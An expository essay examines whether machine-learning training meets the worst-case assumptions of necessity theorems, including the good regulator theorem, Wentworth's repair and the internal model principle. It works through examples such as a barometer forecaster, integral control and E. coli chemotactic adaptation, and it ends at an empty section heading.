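# Do training distributions supply the robustness and variety that necessity theorems assume?

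## What the theorems assume and what training provides

A necessity theorem has the form "any system that performs this well must have this internal structure". Such theorems come from cybernetics, control theory and the theory of artificial agents, and the structure is usually some sort of model of the system's surroundings. In the best-known early example, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a device that controls something as successfully and as simply as possible must be a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that the behaviour of an agent able to pursue a large enough family of goals encodes a predictive model of its environment.

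Necessity theorems are attractive because they let us infer something about a system's inner workings from sufficiently good performance alone, whatever its architecture or training. But they typically assume that the system succeeds in every situation in some large family, such as under every disturbance or for every goal up to a certain complexity. Training in machine learning instead adjusts a system until it does well on average over a finite sample of examples. How far training meets a theorem's assumptions, and how much of the conclusion still holds when it falls short, has to be worked out separately for each theorem.

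### Policies, world models and regret

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy as a rule that takes an agent's current task and everything it has observed and done so far, and gives a probability for each available action. A thermostat has a policy in this sense, and so does a chess program that looks up its replies in a stored table. The definition doesn't specify how the agent chooses, so deriving an agent's inner structure from its policy alone would be informative.

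Zhu notes that people use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. The theorems need a stricter definition. For Richens and colleagues, a world model is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities. For every state s, action a and possible next state s′, it gives a number that differs from the true probability of reaching s′ by no more than a stated error. Anyone with these estimates can predict how any plan will unfold by chaining the steps together. It is enough that a fixed procedure can compute the estimates from the agent's policy, even if the agent doesn't hold them in a separate component or a readable format.

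A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result any policy could achieve in the same situation. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a broken machine or find an engineer. Suppose the best possible policy succeeds 80% of the time and the robot succeeds 60% of the time. The robot's regret is 20 percentage points, or 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25 as a share of what was achievable. The comparison with the best policy matters because some tasks are hard for every policy. A robot that succeeds 5% of the time has no regret if no policy could do better.

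### Success everywhere and success on average

A worst-case condition limits regret in every situation of a family. An average-case condition limits only the mean regret, with each situation weighted by its probability under some distribution. Richens and colleagues assume a worst-case bound, since it covers each goal in the family separately. Zhu writes the training objective for a general-purpose agent as the expected total reward, averaged over environments and tasks. Because the best achievable reward in each situation is fixed, maximizing mean reward also minimizes mean regret.

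The gap between the two conditions is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let the mean regret be ε, and let one particular situation have probability p and regret r. Regret is never negative, so good results elsewhere cannot cancel bad ones here, and the situation alone contributes p × r to the mean. Hence p × r ≤ ε, which gives

r ≤ ε/p.

An agent can reach this limit exactly by performing perfectly everywhere else. If mean regret is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, regret can be at most 0.02 in a situation that comes up half the time. In a situation that comes up one time in a hundred, the limit is 1, which is total failure, so the inequality allows any regret there and in anything rarer. What the agent does in a situation of probability zero, outside the support of the distribution, has no effect on the mean.

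When there are many possible situations, mean regret must be very small to guarantee a worst-case bound. If a million situations are equally likely and the theorem needs regret of at most 0.1 in each, the mean must be at most 0.1 divided by a million, or 0.0000001, to guarantee this. Few training runs could demonstrate a mean that low.

A low mean regret limits how often regret can be high. If the mean is ε, the probability of regret above t is at most ε/t, so with a mean of 0.01, at most a tenth of the distribution can have regret above 0.1. Whether this is enough for a theorem depends on its proof. A proof that extracts a world model from an agent's choices needs good choices in particular situations, which may be rare.

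The learner does not even have access to the true average. In i.i.d. training, it sees examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution and can only reduce the average over those examples. The chance that n independent examples all miss a situation of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). For a situation of probability one in a million and a sample of a million, that is about 37%. With three million examples, it falls to 5%. If there are a thousand such situations, together making up only a thousandth of the distribution, a sample of a million will miss about 370 of them. Most of the others will appear once or twice, and each appearance carries a millionth of the weight in the average.

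In a rich environment, nearly every fully specified situation is rare. Twenty independent yes-or-no features, each as likely to be present as absent, combine in 1,048,576 ways, each with a probability of about one in a million. A million random examples miss about 39% of them. With forty features, the same number of examples covers less than a millionth of the combinations. Trained systems still often do well on combinations absent from training because they generalize from similar ones, so these gaps do not mean a system will fail. But a good training score cannot rule out failure on the missing combinations, and the theorems' hypotheses require that it be ruled out.

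### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is a convenient case because it has a short proof and involves both kinds of condition. They describe regulation with five sets: disturbances D, events S in the system, events R in the regulator, outcomes Z, and a subset G of good outcomes. Their example is a hunter shooting at a passing pheasant. D covers the angle of the bird's approach, the wind and the light. S covers the motion of bird and gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and G contains the outcomes in which the shot hits. By their first definition, R is a good regulator only if the outcome falls in G for all values of D. This is purely a worst-case condition, since a single angle of flight at which the hunter always misses violates it.

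For the proof, however, they define successful regulation as minimal entropy of the outcomes. Entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), measures how widely a probability distribution spreads, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Outcomes can have low entropy without being good. Harwood (2024), in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, repeats the example of a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, which is useless even though the entropy is close to zero.

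The theorem states that, under this criterion, the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, so each value of S always produces the same value of R. The proof first rules out regulators that, in some state, mix actions leading to different outcomes. Such a regulator could shift probability toward whichever of those outcomes is already more common overall. This would make the distribution more lopsided and lower its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In Harwood's example with three equally likely states, mixing two actions in one state leaves an entropy of about 0.65 bits, while always taking the better action brings it to zero. Mixing actions that lead to the same outcome doesn't raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity and remove it in the second step by fixing one action per state. They call the resulting mapping from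 states to actions a model.

Replacing "all values of D" with entropy brings a probability distribution into the hypothesis, because H(Z) depends on how often each state of the system occurs. Rare states then count for little. Consider a regulator that always produces the same outcome, except in one state with a probability of one in a million, where it produces another. Its entropy is about 0.00002 bits. The theorem assumes exact optimality and so excludes this regulator if a perfect one exists, but the exception would make little difference to a designer or training process that settles for nearly minimal entropy.

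The distribution can also affect which regulator is optimal. Harwood remarks that changing the distribution over states changes the final entropy but not the optimal regulator. This is true of the paper's worked example, where a single outcome can be reached from every state, but it seems to be false in general. Suppose state 1 allows outcome a or b, state 2 allows a or c, and state 3 allows b or c. No outcome can be reached from all three states, so the best regulator produces the same outcome in two of them and a different one in the third. Entropy is lowest when the third is the rarest state, so a regulator that minimizes entropy gives up consistency where the distribution puts the least weight. In state 2, it should therefore produce a if state 3 is the rarest, but c if state 1 is.

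### How a constant policy can qualify

A constant function is still a function, so the theorem's conclusion can hold without anything one would want to call a model. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, such as 63 degrees. This regulator is optimal, and its action is a constant function of the hole's position, so nobody could learn from the putter where the hole is. Harwood likewise finds it unreasonable to count a regulator as a model of a system if it takes the same value whatever the system does.

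Thobani also objects to the word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title. The proof starts from a good regulator and constructs one that acts as a function of the state, so it shows that if good regulators exist, at least one of them is such a function, not that all of them are. Conant and Ashby largely concede this when they comment that optimal regulators that are not models may exist but are unnecessarily complex. However, a regulator counts as simpler here only because it makes no random choices, and Thobani points out that a regulator without randomness may well be harder to build than one with a little noise.

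Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, also objects that the proof lets the regulator see the system's full state when it chooses its action, so a device that merely copies the state to its output would count as a model. This is easy to fix by giving the regulator an observation X from which the state can be computed, instead of the state itself. Its action must still be a function of the state. Even then, the theorem establishes only that the regulator behaves like one that first works out the state and then acts. A lookup table from observations to actions would behave the same way.

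Another response is to accept trivial models and prove a more general theorem. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, start from a set of joint states of agent and environment that lies within the good states and that the pair never leaves once inside. Such a set exists for any successful regulator. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with it. They prove that these beliefs update consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor input. Their result needs none of the 1970 theorem's simplicity assumptions, and it covers agents that see only part of their environment. It gives a rich interpretation of a detective who eliminates suspects, but it also covers a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so is assigned a belief that never changes.

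The problem seems to be that success in the golf green and doorstop examples never depends on doing different things in different circumstances. Then no performance standard, however strict, can force a system to carry information about its circumstances. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) states the principle that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. A non-trivial conclusion therefore requires the theorem to assume both good performance and tasks varied enough that good performance is impossible without the structure in question.

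### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth supplies the variety by giving the regulator its information in two stages. The regulator first receives an observation X about the system and stores some of it in a memory M. Later it receives a second piece of information, Y, which determines the decision problem it faces, or in Wentworth's terms, which game it plays. By then X is no longer available, so the regulator must act on M and Y alone.

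The repaired theorem has four conditions. The regulator must maximize expected utility. Information must arrive in at least two rounds, so that the regulator has to store something in between. The memory M must hold as little information as optimal action permits. And the later decision problems must be rich enough that, for any two observations that give different probabilities for the state of the system, the best action after the first differs from the best action after the second for at least one value of Y. Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each system state given what the regulator observed. This means that two observations produce the same M exactly when they give the same probabilities.

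Each direction of this equivalence has a short argument. If two observations yield the same posterior, they pose the same optimization problem for every Y, so the same strategy is best after both, and a memory that differed between them would hold more information than necessary. If they yield different posteriors, the best action differs for some Y. Because the regulator chooses its action using only M and Y, M must then differ too. Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the optimal strategy is unique and sketches how to drop that assumption.

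A small example shows why the fourth condition matters. Suppose a forecaster reads a barometer in the morning, and the probability of rain is 0.2 after one possible reading and 0.3 after another. In the afternoon, the forecaster can take a bet that wins 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. If p is the probability of rain, the expected gain is 2p − 1, which is −0.6 after the first reading and −0.4 after the second. The forecaster should decline in both cases, so merging the two readings in memory doesn't reduce the expected gain. Since the theorem requires the smallest sufficient memory, that memory must merge them.

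Suppose the forecaster is also offered a ticket that costs 0.25 and pays 1 if it rains. If the probability of rain is p, the ticket's expected gain is p − 0.25. The gain is −0.05 when p is 0.2 and +0.05 when p is 0.3, so the forecaster should refuse the ticket after one reading and buy it after the other. Only a decision problem with a threshold between 0.2 and 0.3 requires different actions after the two readings. The merged memory would still be optimal for any number of bets with thresholds at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, whatever the stakes.

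The same example shows what happens when the decisive problem is rare. Suppose the two readings are equally common and the 0.25 ticket makes up a fraction q of all offers. A forecaster with a merged memory treats the ticket the same way after both readings. This is wrong after one of them, so the forecaster loses 0.05 on half of these offers, and its mean regret is 0.025q. If one offer in a thousand is such a ticket, the mean regret is 0.000025 per offer. Any positive q is enough for the theorem, because it requires exact optimality first and compares memory only among regulators that meet that requirement. A learning process that stops at a small positive regret, or that penalizes memory even slightly, may well end with the merged memory. If q is zero, even a perfectly optimal forecaster does not need to keep the readings apart.

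A smaller set of decision problems still supports a weaker conclusion. With thresholds only at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, an optimal forecaster must still remember which of four intervals the probability lies in. In general, k − 1 thresholds are enough to separate k different probabilities for a single event, provided that one falls in each gap. The forecaster has to remember only the distinctions that its decision problems test. This suggests that asking which distinctions the training tasks test, and how often, is more useful than asking whether the variety condition holds.

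The post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that an agent that wants to maximize utility needs to model only utility, so an accurate value function (an estimate of how much future reward each state or action will bring) can suffice without a model of the environment. This objection applies even to the repaired version of the theorem. On this view, regulator theorems do not conflict with the success of model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns values or actions directly. A reply to the post, evidently from Wentworth, accepts the point fully for the original theorem and at least partly for the new one.

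The rain example suggests how the two positions fit together. If the even-odds bet is the only decision, betting has negative value after both readings, and the forecaster can forget the weather entirely. For a single ticket, the forecaster need only remember whether it is worth buying. But a ticket with price c has value p − c, so anyone who knows the exact value of one ticket, or can decide correctly at every price, must know p. How much information values carry about the world therefore depends on how many different decisions they have to support and how precise they have to be.

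### From theorems to selection, and when a hypothesis fails

Necessity theorems are also called selection theorems. Wentworth's *Some existing selection theorems* (2021) uses the term for results about which kinds of agent a process such as natural selection, market competition or training will favour across a broad class of environments. The name emphasises the process that produces a system rather than the finished system. Such a result is informative about real systems only if the process that produced them rewards what the theorem assumes.

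A theorem's assumptions sometimes closely fit the selection process, as with the Kelly criterion, one of Wentworth's examples. It applies to gamblers and investors who face a long series of independent bets and can stake up to their whole wealth each time. Those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth achieve the highest long-run growth with probability 1. In such a market, growth of wealth also determines who ends up with most of the money, so the theorem and the selection process concern the same quantity. For the repaired regulator theorem, the process would have to favour both good outcomes and a memory that holds little information. Ordinary training rewards good outcomes on average but usually does not directly reward keeping memory as small as possible. Coherence theorems derive utility maximization from the assumption that agents avoid strategies that another strategy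 beats outright. Wentworth attaches a general caveat to them, which is that selection can be expected to produce the structure at least approximately if the assumptions can be matched to the selection process at all, the space of strategies is rich enough, and the process can find the better ones.

A theorem of the form "if A, then B" implies nothing about B when A is false. So evidence that training fails to produce success in every situation is not evidence that trained systems lack world models. A network may acquire one because its training included prediction, or because a compact model was easier to learn than a long list of separate responses. Richens and colleagues report that their procedure recovered accurate world models even from agents that strongly violated their theorem's competence assumption. The theorem does not explain why those agents had world models, and it does not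 guarantee that other agents that violate the assumption will have them.

The theorem still has one use in such cases, through its contrapositive. If an inspection shows that B is absent, A must fail somewhere. Someone who found that the forecaster's memory merged the two barometer readings could infer, without watching any bets, that the forecaster does worse than necessary on some possible offer. From the proof, they could also tell that this offer is a ticket priced between 0.2 and 0.3.

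Several recent theorems use weaker premises to support weaker conclusions. Nayebi assumes a bound on mean regret. In *World Models in Pieces* (2026), Lu, Wu and colleagues show that any suboptimal policy that acts deterministically on the current state and goal breaks every fixed worst-case bound once goals may be long enough. They derive guarantees for single transitions instead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) concerns agents that learn values for multiple goals. Other results keep the strong premise, including the internal model principle of control theory, which concerns controllers that cancel persistent disturbances, and a theorem by Richens and Everitt on agents that cope with interventions, meaning outside changes to how variables in the environment get their values. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces both the causal theorem and the goal theorem back to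 Conant and Ashby.

| Result | What must vary | Over what range | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good regulator theorem (Conant and Ashby) | State of the system | All states, weighted by probability; entropy exactly minimal | The simplest optimal regulator acts as a function of the state, possibly a constant one |
| Repaired version (Wentworth) | Later decision problem | At least one problem that separates each pair of posteriors; exact optimality | The smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to the posterior |
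| Internal model principle (as in Thobani) | Starting state of the source of disturbances | Every starting state; perfect regulation in the long run | The controller's states mirror those of the source one to one |
| Causal theorem (as in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*) | Interventions on the environment | A whole family of interventions; low regret | An approximate causal model |
| Goal theorem (Richens and colleagues) | Goals | Every goal up to a given depth; bounded failure rate | All transition probabilities, within a stated error |
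| Certification of single transitions (Lu and colleagues) | Goals that isolate one transition | A constructed set of such goals; bounded failure rate | The probability of that transition, within a stated error |
| Average-case theorem (Nayebi) | Diagnostic goals | Mean regret over a uniform distribution on those goals | Transition probabilities that are accurate on average |
| Value-based theorem (*Inverting the Bellman Equation*) | Goals for which the agent learns values | Enough goals; almost any choice of them will do | A unique world model |

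## The internal model principle and adaptation in bacteria

The internal model principle of control theory has a stronger premise than Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem. It assumes that the controller brings its error to exactly zero, and still does so when the system it controls changes slightly. It also reaches a more specific conclusion, that the controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances.

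Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, and the outside source of disturbances and targets the exosystem. In a car with cruise control, the car is the plant, and the exosystem produces the slope of the road and the speed the driver wants. The error is the gap between the actual and desired speeds. In *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham (1975) studied linear systems, in which every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. Regulation is structurally stable if the system stays stable and the long-run error stays at zero after small changes of specified types in the system's parameters. Francis and Wonham proved that this requires the regulator to use feedback of the variable it regulates, and the feedback loop to contain a model of the exosystem's dynamics, with a copy for each regulated variable.

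The copy can be very simple. *Symmetry invariance for adapting biological systems* (2010) describes it as a subsystem that is driven by the error and can produce any of the outside signals by itself once the error is zero. A constant disturbance obeys the equation d′ = 0, so the copy is an integrator, a component that adds up past errors and holds its value when the error is zero. If the disturbance is a sine wave, the copy is an oscillator of the same frequency.

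Structural stability covers only some kinds of change. The linear regulator tolerates any change to the plant that keeps the plant linear and the whole loop stable (Bin, Astolfi and colleagues, 2018, *About Robustness of Internal Model-Based Control for Linear and Nonlinear Systems*). But any change to the exosystem's dynamics, even a linear one, destroys the guarantee. The guarantee therefore holds for a constant disturbance of any size, but not if the disturbance starts to vary over time.

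### A regulator with one variable

Suppose a variable x should be zero and obeys

x′ = −ax + ku + d.

In this equation, a is the positive rate at which x decays by itself, u is the control, k is the gain, or strength of the control's effect, and d is a constant disturbance that the controller can measure. A designer who believes that the gain is k₀ can compute the control in advance as u = −d/k₀. If the gain is k₀, the last two terms cancel and x decays to zero. If the true gain is 10% larger, the equation becomes x′ = −ax − 0.1d, and x settles at −0.1d/a. With a = 1 and d = 5, this is a permanent error of size 0.5, because the controller does not respond to x.

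Integral control sets u′ = −cx, with c positive. The control can stop changing only when x = 0, so the loop has no resting point with an error. To check that x actually gets there, differentiate the first equation and substitute for u′:

x″ + ax′ + kcx = 0.

This is the equation of a damped spring, and its solutions decay to zero for every positive k. The controller can be built without knowing d or k. If a = 1 and d = 5, u settles at −5 when k is 1 and at about −4.55 when k is 1.1, and x returns to zero in both cases.

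If the gain stays at k₀, the integrator has no advantage, because the precomputed control also brings x to zero for every d, without the overshoot that integral control can cause. So when the controller can measure the disturbance, perfect regulation alone does not imply an internal model. The internal model becomes necessary when regulation must also hold under perturbations of k. Perturbing a would not make it necessary, since the precomputed control succeeds for every positive a as long as k equals k₀.

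Two values of the gain k are enough to exclude the precomputed control. Suppose u is a continuous function f(x, d) of the current error and disturbance. To hold x at zero, f(0, d) must equal −d/k, but for a given nonzero d, f(0, d) is a single number and can match only one value of k. A controller that succeeds with both gains must therefore have a memory that can settle at different values. The theorem assumes success for a whole neighbourhood of parameters, but training on only two gains would already exclude these memoryless rules if it required exactly zero error.

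Few training processes demand that. The rule u = −gx has no memory and leaves an error of d/(a + kg). With g = 110a/k₀, the error is at most 1% of its uncontrolled size, d/a, for every k within 10% of k₀. Wonham (2018) points out in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* that, in general, feedback alone can reduce the error only through high gain. If high gain and a small error are acceptable, the integrator is unnecessary. The precomputed control also does well under an average-case criterion. If the standard deviation of k is 10% of its mean, the best precomputed control has a mean squared error about 1% as large as with no control. If the standard deviation is 1% of the mean, the figure is about 0.01%.

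Wonham proves a version of the principle that uses only sets and functions, so it is not limited to linear systems, and gives two sets of conditions under which the controller must contain an internal model. The first assumes that the controller receives only the error. An internal model is then necessary if regulation is perfect for every starting state of the exosystem, the loop is stable, and the controller's states over time reveal the exosystem's. In the example, the controller's input is zero whatever the size of d, yet it must supply −d/k, so its internal state must be different for each d.

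The second route derives error feedback from structural stability instead of assuming it. To do this, Wonham requires "rich parameter perturbation", meaning that changes in the parameters can carry the exosystem and the plant through all their states while the controller's state stays the same. These changes move the exosystem only to another trajectory of the same dynamics. The condition plays the same role as the varied later decisions in Wentworth's repaired regulator theorem.

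### How E. coli returns to its resting state

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in smooth runs interrupted by tumbles, each of which turns it in a new random direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less and so tends to keep going. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling frequency returns to its earlier value within minutes. This return, called adaptation, keeps the cell sensitive to further changes over a wide range of concentrations. In the terms of the example above, the attractant corresponds to d, and x is the departure of the cell's signalling activity from its resting level.

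Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism. Receptors on the cell surface form complexes with other proteins, and each complex is either active or inactive. Active complexes send the signal to tumble. Attractant makes a complex less likely to be active, while methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptor, make it more likely. The enzyme CheR adds the tags and the enzyme CheB removes them. The crucial assumption is that CheB works only on active complexes. In the simplest version of the mechanism, CheR works at a constant maximal rate, only tagged complexes can be active, and their concentration Eₘ obeys

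dEₘ/dt = V_R − V_B · A/(K + A).

Tagging stops changing only when A = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R), where A is the total activity, V_R and V_B are the maximal rates of the two enzymes (V_R < V_B), and K is a constant of CheB. The attractant concentration does not appear in this expression, so activity must return to the same level after any lasting change in attractant. The amount of tagging adds up past departures from that level, just as u adds up past values of x.

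The resting level depends on the enzymes. With K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, it is 0.5, and doubling V_R raises it to 2. It remains independent of the attractant after this change. Earlier models achieved this independence by assuming that the rate constants depended on the attractant concentration in just the right way, so those models are a biochemical counterpart of the precomputed control.

Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model with several tagging sites per receptor. They started from a cell that adapts almost perfectly, altered its rate constants and enzyme concentrations at random, and exposed each of 6,157 altered cells to a saturating dose of attractant. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, up or down, more than 80% of the altered cells still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. They could also change most rate constants one at a time by several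 orders of magnitude without losing near-perfect adaptation. The time a cell took to adapt, however, varied a great deal.

### Changing the proteins in living cells

Two years later, Barkai and Leibler, with Uri Alon and Michael Surette, published a test of this prediction in living bacteria. They deleted the gene for CheR and reintroduced it under chemical control, which let them vary the amount of the enzyme about a hundredfold. They then added a saturating dose of aspartate and measured tumbling by computerized video tracking of 100 to 400 cells per data point. They measured precision as the steady tumbling frequency of unstimulated cells divided by that of stimulated cells after adaptation, so 1 means perfect adaptation.

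As CheR rose from 0.4 to 6 times its normal level, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one minute and the resting tumbling frequency roughly tripled. Precision stayed at 1 to within experimental error, even at about 50 times the normal level. Cells with no CheR at all did not tumble and could not adapt. The team got similar results when they changed other proteins in the network:

| Change | Resting tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
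|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheZ, which switches off the tumble signal, absent | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
| Six proteins at about 5 times normal | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

The resting frequency varies more than tenfold across these rows, while the precision never differs detectably from 1. But the standard deviations are as high as 0.14, so the measurements cannot distinguish perfect adaptation from adaptation that is several per cent off.

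Exact adaptation seems to depend on the simpler of two feedback loops, in which CheB removes tags only from active complexes. In the other loop, active complexes speed up CheB by attaching phosphate to it, and many biologists had thought that this was responsible for exact adaptation. The experiment included a strain whose CheB lacked the part that receives the phosphate, and those cells still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13.

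Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) connected these findings to control theory in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*. They showed that integral control is built into the structure of the Barkai–Leibler model, and they argued that any robust implementation of perfect adaptation needs some form of it. According to *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022), Gupta and Khammash later proved a necessity theorem of this kind for reaction networks whose set point depends on two reaction rates. The integration requires at least two molecular species when reactions occur at random, though one can be enough in their deterministic setting.

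The integrator may be hard to find by looking at a network diagram. *Systems Biology* describes a circuit in which a signal raises the level of x, x promotes the production of both y and the response z, and y removes z. Nothing else in the circuit depends on z. If z settles quickly, it is proportional to x/y. Since y′ = px − qy for some constants p and q, dividing by y gives (ln y)′ = p·x/y − q, which is proportional to z minus a fixed value. The logarithm of y therefore integrates the error in z, although no component of the cell computes a logarithm. A necessity theorem can guarantee a structure that becomes visible only after a change of variables, which makes it hard to find by inspecting parts.

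### Where the perturbations come from

The theorem's hypothesis is relevant here because real cells differ in their parameters. Barkai and Leibler's reference cell has 10,000 receptor complexes but only 200 molecules of CheR, so few that their number fluctuates by chance. When they varied CheR between 100 and 300 molecules in the model, resting activity and adaptation time changed together. Experimenters had already observed this correlation among genetically identical bacteria, which differ in both properties but all adapt. Mutations add variation between populations.

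Natural selection therefore acts on a lineage whose members have somewhat different parameters. A mechanism that worked only at one exact ratio of CheR to CheB would fail to some degree in most of them. This variation is closer to what the theorem assumes than ordinary training is, although some training methods add noise to a network's weights. The theorem assumes every perturbation in a neighbourhood, however, and selection supplies only a distribution of them. But the scalar example suggests that a few different values can favour an integrator if errors are penalised heavily enough. Once a cell has an integrator, it keeps working far outside the range that favoured it, even with 50 times the normal amount of CheR, though such cells are unlikely to have been common in the history of the species.

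It is less certain that selection for exact adaptation produced the mechanism. Mutants that adapt only partially are very poor at chemotaxis, even when their resting tumbling frequency is nearly normal. Mutants with an unusual tumbling frequency but normal adaptation do about as well as ordinary cells. This is good evidence that adaptation matters, but Alon and colleagues allowed that its exactness might be a side effect of a mechanism that evolved for something else, such as amplifying weak signals.

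It is also unclear whether adaptation has to be exact. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* (2023) suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues remarked in *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis* that researchers had made little effort to measure the precision in *E. coli* or to find out when it fails. If near-perfect adaptation is enough, a leaky integrator will do. With u′ = −cx − δu, where δ is a small leak, the error settles at d/(a + kc/δ), which is d/101 when a, k and c are 1 and δ is 0.01. In the bacterium, the enzyme CheB would cause such a leak if it occasionally removed tags from inactive complexes.

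### What an integrator cannot cancel

An integrator models only one kind of disturbance, a constant one. If d grows at a steady rate r, x settles at r/(kc) rather than zero. This failure is useful to *E. coli* because a cell swimming up a gradient meets a rising concentration, and the lasting departure from its resting activity keeps it tumbling less than usual. In Barkai and Leibler's simulations, a change in receptor occupancy of less than 1% per second produced a drift of about a micron per second. A second integrator would cancel the effect of a steady rise too, and the cell could no longer follow a steady gradient.

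Nonlinear plants raise a more general difficulty. A nonlinear system usually turns a sine wave into an output that also contains multiples of its frequency, potentially infinitely many, and a controller with a finite number of oscillators cannot match them all. Bin and colleagues conjecture that, in general, no finite-dimensional regulator can keep the error at exactly zero under every small smooth change to the plant, even when the exosystem is known. Regulators can still meet weaker goals. One that keeps the error below a fixed tolerance still does so after sufficiently small changes, and one with suitable oscillators can remove the error's average and chosen frequencies, provided the loop settles into a periodic motion. Constant disturbances are easier to handle because an integrator stops changing only when the error is zero, even in a nonlinear loop, as long as the loop stays stable.

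If the conjecture is right, exact robust success is impossible for most nonlinear systems with varying disturbances, so a theorem that assumes it does not apply to them. A theorem that covers these systems would have to assume approximate regulation instead. The high-gain rule u = −gx shows that keeping the error within a fixed tolerance may not require an internal model, so a useful approximate theorem would also have to limit the gain or make the tolerance very small.

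### Does the copy deserve to be called a model?

Thobani objects that the principle's criteria for an internal model are too permissive. Wonham's general version requires that the controller's next state depend only on its current state while regulation is perfect, and that different exosystem states correspond to different controller states. The second criterion excludes a controller that stays constant while the exosystem changes, like the fixed putter on the sloping golf green. Thobani's counterexample is the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground, where the terrain is the exosystem, the frame is the plant and the spring is the controller. A higher bump presses harder on the spring, so each terrain height corresponds to a different spring length, yet nobody would say that the spring models the terrain. Thobani would require a model to make predictions that represent variables in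 the target system and that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

Writers on alignment forums have raised a related objection, that Wonham's criteria cannot distinguish a model that keeps track of its object from one that matches it by coincidence. Two accurate clocks in different towns, for example, match perfectly, but moving the hands of one does nothing to the other. The criteria also apply only once regulation is perfect, so they leave open how the controller responds when things go wrong.

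The clock objection is weaker against the linear regulator than against the general version. If d changes to a new constant value, the resulting error drives u to the new −d/k, so the integrator's state depends causally on the disturbance. Similarly, in *E. coli*, a lasting rise in attractant causes a lasting rise in tagging. Thobani's demand for predictions is harder to meet. An integrator at rest can be read as predicting that the disturbance will stay as it is, which is correct but barely informative. An oscillator that matches a sine wave does better, because it keeps producing the right values while the error is zero. Wonham writes that the principle "crudely represents only a primitive 'intelligence'".

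By the definition that Richens and colleagues use, the integral controller has no world model. Predicting what an action will do to x requires the value of k, but the controller's resting state contains only the ratio d/k, which is the same for a disturbance of 5 with a gain of 1 as for a disturbance of 10 with a gain of 2. The integrator doesn't need the value of k because the perturbations that make it necessary also require it to work whatever the gain is. The precomputed control, which the theorem excludes, does depend on a correct value of k.

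## Trained networks and evolved organisms under changes to their own parameters

The internal model principle assumes that a system still succeeds exactly after every small change in specified parameters, for as long as the change lasts. Neither evolution nor network training explicitly requires this, but both expose systems to changes in their own parameters. Genes mutate, and engineers add noise to a network's weights or round them to save memory. The pressure this creates towards an internal model depends mainly on the size and duration of the changes.

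### A regulator with a jittering gain

In the regulator x′ = −ax + ku + d, whose precomputed control u = −d/k₀ assumes a gain of k₀, the true gain k can stand for a network's last weight, which multiplies its output. Suppose that k = k₀(1 + δ), where δ takes a random value between −0.1 and 0.1, all equally likely, and then stays fixed. The error settles at −δd/a. The mean of δ² is 0.1²/3, so the mean squared error is

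(0.1²/3)(d/a)² ≈ 0.0033(d/a)².

Without control, the squared error would be (d/a)². The precomputed control removes 99.67% of that, so an integrator can remove only the remaining 0.33%. If the integrator's extra memory adds a penalty C in the same units, perhaps because the training objective penalizes complexity, the integrator reduces the total only when C is below 0.0033(d/a)². With a = 1 and d = 5, this limit is about 0.083, compared with an uncontrolled squared error of 25.

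Judging the regulator by its worst gain in the interval, rather than by the mean, only triples the squared error, to 0.01(d/a)². Widening the jitter has more effect, because the mean squared error grows with the square of the width. At ±50% it is 0.083(d/a)², 25 times its value at ±10%.

The benefit of an integrator also depends on how long each change in the gain lasts. Under integral control, the error decays no faster than e^(−at/2), however strongly the integrator responds. If the gain jumps to new values at intervals much shorter than 2/a, errors in opposite directions cancel before x can follow them, so the precomputed control leaves little error for an integrator to correct.

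The figure of 0.0033 also follows from curvature. The squared error is a parabola in δ, (d/a)²δ², and its second derivative is 2(d/a)². Half of this times the variance of δ gives 0.0033(d/a)². With an integrator, the curvature is zero because the settled error does not depend on the gain. In a network, the curvature of the loss (the error measure that training reduces) varies with direction in weight space, and a minimum with low curvature is called flat. Structural stability would require the settled error to be completely flat in all the specified directions.

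### Selection for mutational robustness

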